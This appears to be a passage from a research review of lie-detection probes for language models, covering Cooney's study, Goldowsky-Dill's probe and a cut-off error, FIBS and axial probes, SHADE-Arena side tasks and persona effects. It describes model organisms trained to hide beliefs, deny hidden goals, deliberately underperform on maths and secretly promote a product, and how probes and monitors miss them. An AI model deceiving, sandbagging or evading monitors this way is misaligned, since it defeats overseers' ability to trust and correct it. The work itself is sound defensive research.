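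Results from models trained to say false things are harder to interpret. Cooney, in the "Did you lie?" study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned a reflex that involves no conflicting belief. Cooney surveyed seven families of "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs that their lies were supposed to contradict.

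This matters for a probe's score. Suppose a share q of the supposed lies involve no conflicting belief, and a lie probe scores them like honest answers. Then

measured AUC = (1 − q) · AUC + q · 0.5

If q is 40%, even a perfect lie probe scores only 0.80, and the missing 0.20 says nothing about the probe.

Labels based on neutral questions can also be wrong. In one published dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers questions about hazardous knowledge correctly in harmless phrasings but wrongly in a harmful one. Cooney had another model review the answer key, and that model disagreed with the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers.

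Verifying that a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a way of detecting the lie, so a verified test set contains only lies that some method can detect.

### A probe trained on contrasting instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, set the pattern for much of the later work. Cooney followed their method in these steps:

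1. Take short factual statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and place them in the model's turn, after a system prompt that asks for either honesty or deception.
2. Cut the last five words of each statement.
3. Train a probe on the hidden states of the last five remaining tokens, at one layer.
4. Score a new response by averaging the probe's scores over all its tokens, leaving out any reasoning that precedes the answer.

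The probe reads most of the statements before they are finished, so the model hasn't yet asserted anything false. The labels therefore record which instruction the model received. The researchers hope that a model that decides to deceive without being told to will be in a similar state.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a cut-off meant to flag 1% of honest ones. This is a demanding standard. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, then

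share of lies caught = Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 2.33 )

| AUC | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 9% |

Cooney could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The cut-off was supposed to be the score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. With the intended cut-off, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%.

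The direction of this change is surprising, because averages vary less than single-token scores, which should make the corrected cut-off lower. Some short, honest replies with high scores may explain it. A five-word reply contributes few tokens to the pool but counts as much as a long essay when each response counts once. The error affected only the cut-off, so it couldn't have changed an AUC.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* that the method generalised to concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance but also flagged some honest responses. They found that the choice of the two contrasting instructions matters a lot, and got better results by targeting specific kinds of deception. Cooney tried their more varied training data on about thirty models, with inconsistent results. Balanced accuracy,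 the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on another.

### Asking the model whether it lied

Cooney also trained a new probe on a different token position. After the model responds, the researcher asks, "Did you lie in the last message?", and the probe reads the hidden state at the model's yes-or-no answer token. The question is meant to prompt the model to use whatever it represents about its own honesty. Poulis and colleagues added "Is the following correct?" to statements for a similar purpose.

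In the training data, the system prompt told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The model then answered a question about which country a famous city is in. Cooney kept only questions that the model answered correctly without such a prompt, and discarded cases in which a model told to be honest falsely confessed to lying.

The filtering ensures that "yes" appears only after lies, so a probe could identify some lies just by detecting that word. It would miss the liars who deny lying. If half the liars confessed, such a probe would have an AUC of 0.75 on the training data, but only 0.5 on models that always deny lying. Reporting the AUC separately for transcripts that end in "no" would remove this cue.

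The method also depends on how accurately a model can report on itself. Llama-3.3-70B, which had not been trained to have any hidden behaviour, produced false confessions to four such behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney compared these two probes with two other detectors. One is a classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated follow-up questions. The other is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript and the model's reasoning but not the system prompt.

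The test of prompted lying used trivia questions with 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, for reasons that ranged from pressure to role-play. It covered 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general capability index. Across all models, median balanced accuracy was 0.84 for the averaged probe and 0.82 for the follow-up probe.

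For the harder test, Cooney trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. One kind has a hidden belief that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Another kind deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

Cooney kept only transcripts in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Since the training data included such reasoning, Cooney also tested some of the models on new tasks in which the belief mattered only indirectly. Models with a gender belief acted on it in 60% of cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

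The table compares results on prompted lies with those on the trained models. All the figures are medians, and the prompted results come from the same two base models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

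Cooney concludes that the follow-up probe retained the most signal, but its AUC on the trained models was no higher than the averaged probe's. The two probes differed in how well their cut-offs worked. Cooney set every cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If a cut-off also flags 1% of the honest answers in the test, a probe with an AUC of 0.75 has a balanced accuracy of only 0.54 on the bell-curve model, compared with 0.68 at the best cut-off. The averaged probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 therefore comes mostly from a badly placed cut-off, on top of a real loss of ranking ability, while the follow-up probe's 0.65 is close to the best it could do.

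The trained models differ from the prompted ones both in how they came to lie and in what they lie about, and either difference could explain the drop. To separate the two, Cooney used a system prompt to describe the gender secret to a Qwen model that had not been trained to lie. The averaged probe's AUC was 0.68, so it detected this kind of lie poorly even when the model was only prompted. The follow-up probe's AUC was 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that training caused its drop on the gender models.

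The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained models was 0.82, but Cooney had selected transcripts whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, which favours a detector that reads the reasoning. The judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60 on prompted lies from three Gemma models and Llama-3.3-70B.

### Much more varied training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of the same model organisms and got better results. They trained the probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including role-play games, conversations under pressure and reports that misrepresent a tool's output. Nearly all the lies contradict something in the conversation or a well-known fact, so a reader can label them without studying the model that produced them. A check using another language model estimated that about 0.7% of the labels were wrong.

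Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. Hollinsworth and colleagues included all four combinations of an honest or deceptive first answer with an honest or deceptive reply, so neither the word "yes" nor a false first answer is enough on its own to show whether the final reply is honest. To score a conversation, they insert "Yes." and "No." in turn as the model's reply and take the difference between the probe's two scores. This cancels anything in the earlier conversation that raises or lowers both scores equally.

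The study compared four kinds of probe. The simplest averages the scores of linear probes at up to six layers. Each linear probe reads the last token before the marker that ends the model's turn. The most complex, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers together.

One test used SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which a model performs ordinary tasks with software tools. In some runs it is also told to carry out a hidden side task. The detector has to distinguish steps taken once the side task has begun from earlier steps and from all steps in honest runs. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the visible actions. On BashArena, a similar benchmark, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

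The last-token linear probes scored within 0.05 of the other kinds on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 and the axial probe scored 0.98. All four kinds did far worse on the smallest model in each family, which is relevant to studies of small models such as Sadasivan's. On the three largest models, performance was still improving at 153,000 training examples.

The comparison with language-model monitors favors the probe, because the probe reads hidden states computed from the agent's system prompt and the monitors aren't given that prompt. The prompt contains the instruction to pursue the side task, so a probe that detected only the instruction would score well. If a fifth of the harmless steps came from runs with a side task, such a probe would rank every harmful step above four fifths of the harmless steps and tie it with the rest, for an AUC of 0.90. Computing the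 AUC only within runs that have a side task would remove this advantage.

Other tests used lies that a reader couldn't identify from the transcript alone. On politically sensitive questions, where models developed in China often repeat the government's position, all four kinds of probe had AUCs of at least 0.98 except on the smallest model. This test was easier because it left out answers that the judge found neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive. Truthful and deceptive answers probably also differ in wording, so a surface baseline would be useful.

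Hollinsworth and colleagues used the seven model organisms from Cooney's study that share one base model, and trained an eighth to secretly promote a fictional cloud provider. They asked each model about a hidden goal it had or one it didn't have, and removed the reasoning before scoring its denial. The axial probe had AUCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a gender belief, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms in maths.

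The model's output scores did about as well as the axial probe. After the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the difference between the model's log-probabilities for "No" and "Yes" had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Much of the signal was already in the output scores, as with the logit margin in Villuri and colleagues' logic task, although the models denied having the goals.

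Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone just asks about it. They cite evidence from another method of interpreting hidden states, and the AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but they had kept only lies that a monitor flagged after reading the model's reasoning. Evidence about what the model believes has to come from something other than the probe, because no test could count against the probe if a low score were enough to show that the model has no conflicting belief.

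These results don't directly contradict Cooney's, because the FIBS probes had far more varied training data and the published AUCs for the individual organisms come from the axial probe rather than a linear one. FAR.AI has since released *SynthDeception* (2026), a fully synthetic dataset of more realistic agent tasks in several fields. It is meant for training probes and for testing those trained on FIBS.

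### A scholar of 1500

A model playing a role may represent the character's beliefs as true. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to speak as a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at the time were true, up from 3% to 6% without the persona. The readings of linear truth probes also shifted towards "true".

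If the models reached their answers by consulting the direction that the probe reads, removing that direction should restore the modern answers. Removing a direction w means replacing each hidden state h with

h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

which gives every statement the same probe score before the bias is added. In Ghosh's experiment, this reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

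A probe's score can closely track a model's answers even when the probe's direction has little effect on them. Suppose a persona shifts the hidden state by (3, 3) and the probe's direction is w = (1, 0), so the probe's score rises by 3. Suppose also that the model's preference for "true" is the dot product of the hidden state with (0.1, 1), so the persona raises it by 0.3 + 3 = 3.3. Removing the hidden state's component along w reduces this increase by only 9%, to 3.0. The score and the preference rise together because the persona changes both entries of the hidden state.

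This seems to conflict with Marks and Tegmark's experiment, in which adding a truth direction changed the model's output. But that direction was the whole difference between the class averages, so it included every feature that differs between true and false statements. In the example, adding (3, 3) would change the answer a lot, although w contributes little to it. Their experiment also involved no persona.

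Ghosh's result doesn't prove that the models don't use information about truth, because a model may carry the same information along several directions and still use the others after one is removed. Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona effect but less certain about the mechanism.

In lie detection, a "true" reading is hard to interpret because it may mean only that the current character would accept the statement. If the model has sincerely adopted the scholar's views, it isn't lying by the definition used here, but if it is only acting, the probe has missed a knowing falsehood. Cooney notes the same uncertainty about role-play prompts in the test of prompted lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a related effect in the model they had trained to promote a cloud provider only to business customers. Their probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, at a false-alarm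 rate of 2%. When the prompt said the user was on the free plan, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. They suggest that the model's free-plan persona "believes" it has no hidden goal.

The direction a probe should use may also depend on the model's persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that both the directions for traits such as assertiveness and the performance of probes differ between personas. A probe trained on a model's ordinary assistant persona should therefore be tested separately on each role the model is likely to play.

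### Which results concern the final token

Most of these detectors read something other than the end of the response under suspicion:

| Detector | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | Average over the response |
| Cooney's follow-up probe | The yes-or-no token in a later reply |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues' linear probes | Last token of the model's latest turn, averaged over layers |
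| Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe | Many tokens and layers |
| Ghosh's second probe | The position where the model generates its answer |

Hollinsworth and colleagues' linear probes come closest to a final-token probe, but in most of their tests the last turn was a short reply the researchers had inserted. For the political questions, they also scored answers without a follow-up question, and on the larger Qwen models every kind of probe did worse without one. This suggests that the end of an ordinary answer isn't the best place to look for a lie.

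Flattery has the least evidence of this kind. Ying and colleagues' probes scored near chance on it, but they averaged over the response rather than using only the last token. In a related test, Hollinsworth and colleagues took exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that could change its answer. The probes had to predict whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. The axial probe was close to perfect on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters and consistently beat the linear probes at the last token. But the hint came from an answer key rather than from a user the model might flatter.

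A researcher could test a final-token probe directly on lies by using the same ten-out-of-ten rule to find questions the model answers consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly. The model would answer each question once neutrally and once under pressure to mislead, with the same format and length limit. The probe would then score the final token of each answer, with no follow-up question. If it scores lies higher than neutral correct answers but not higher than neutral mistakes, it is probably detecting errors. If it scores lies higher than both, it may be detecting the pressure, so the researcher should also score truthful answers given under the same pressure. Even a probe that passes these comparisons may miss the misleading but true statements that Berger studied.
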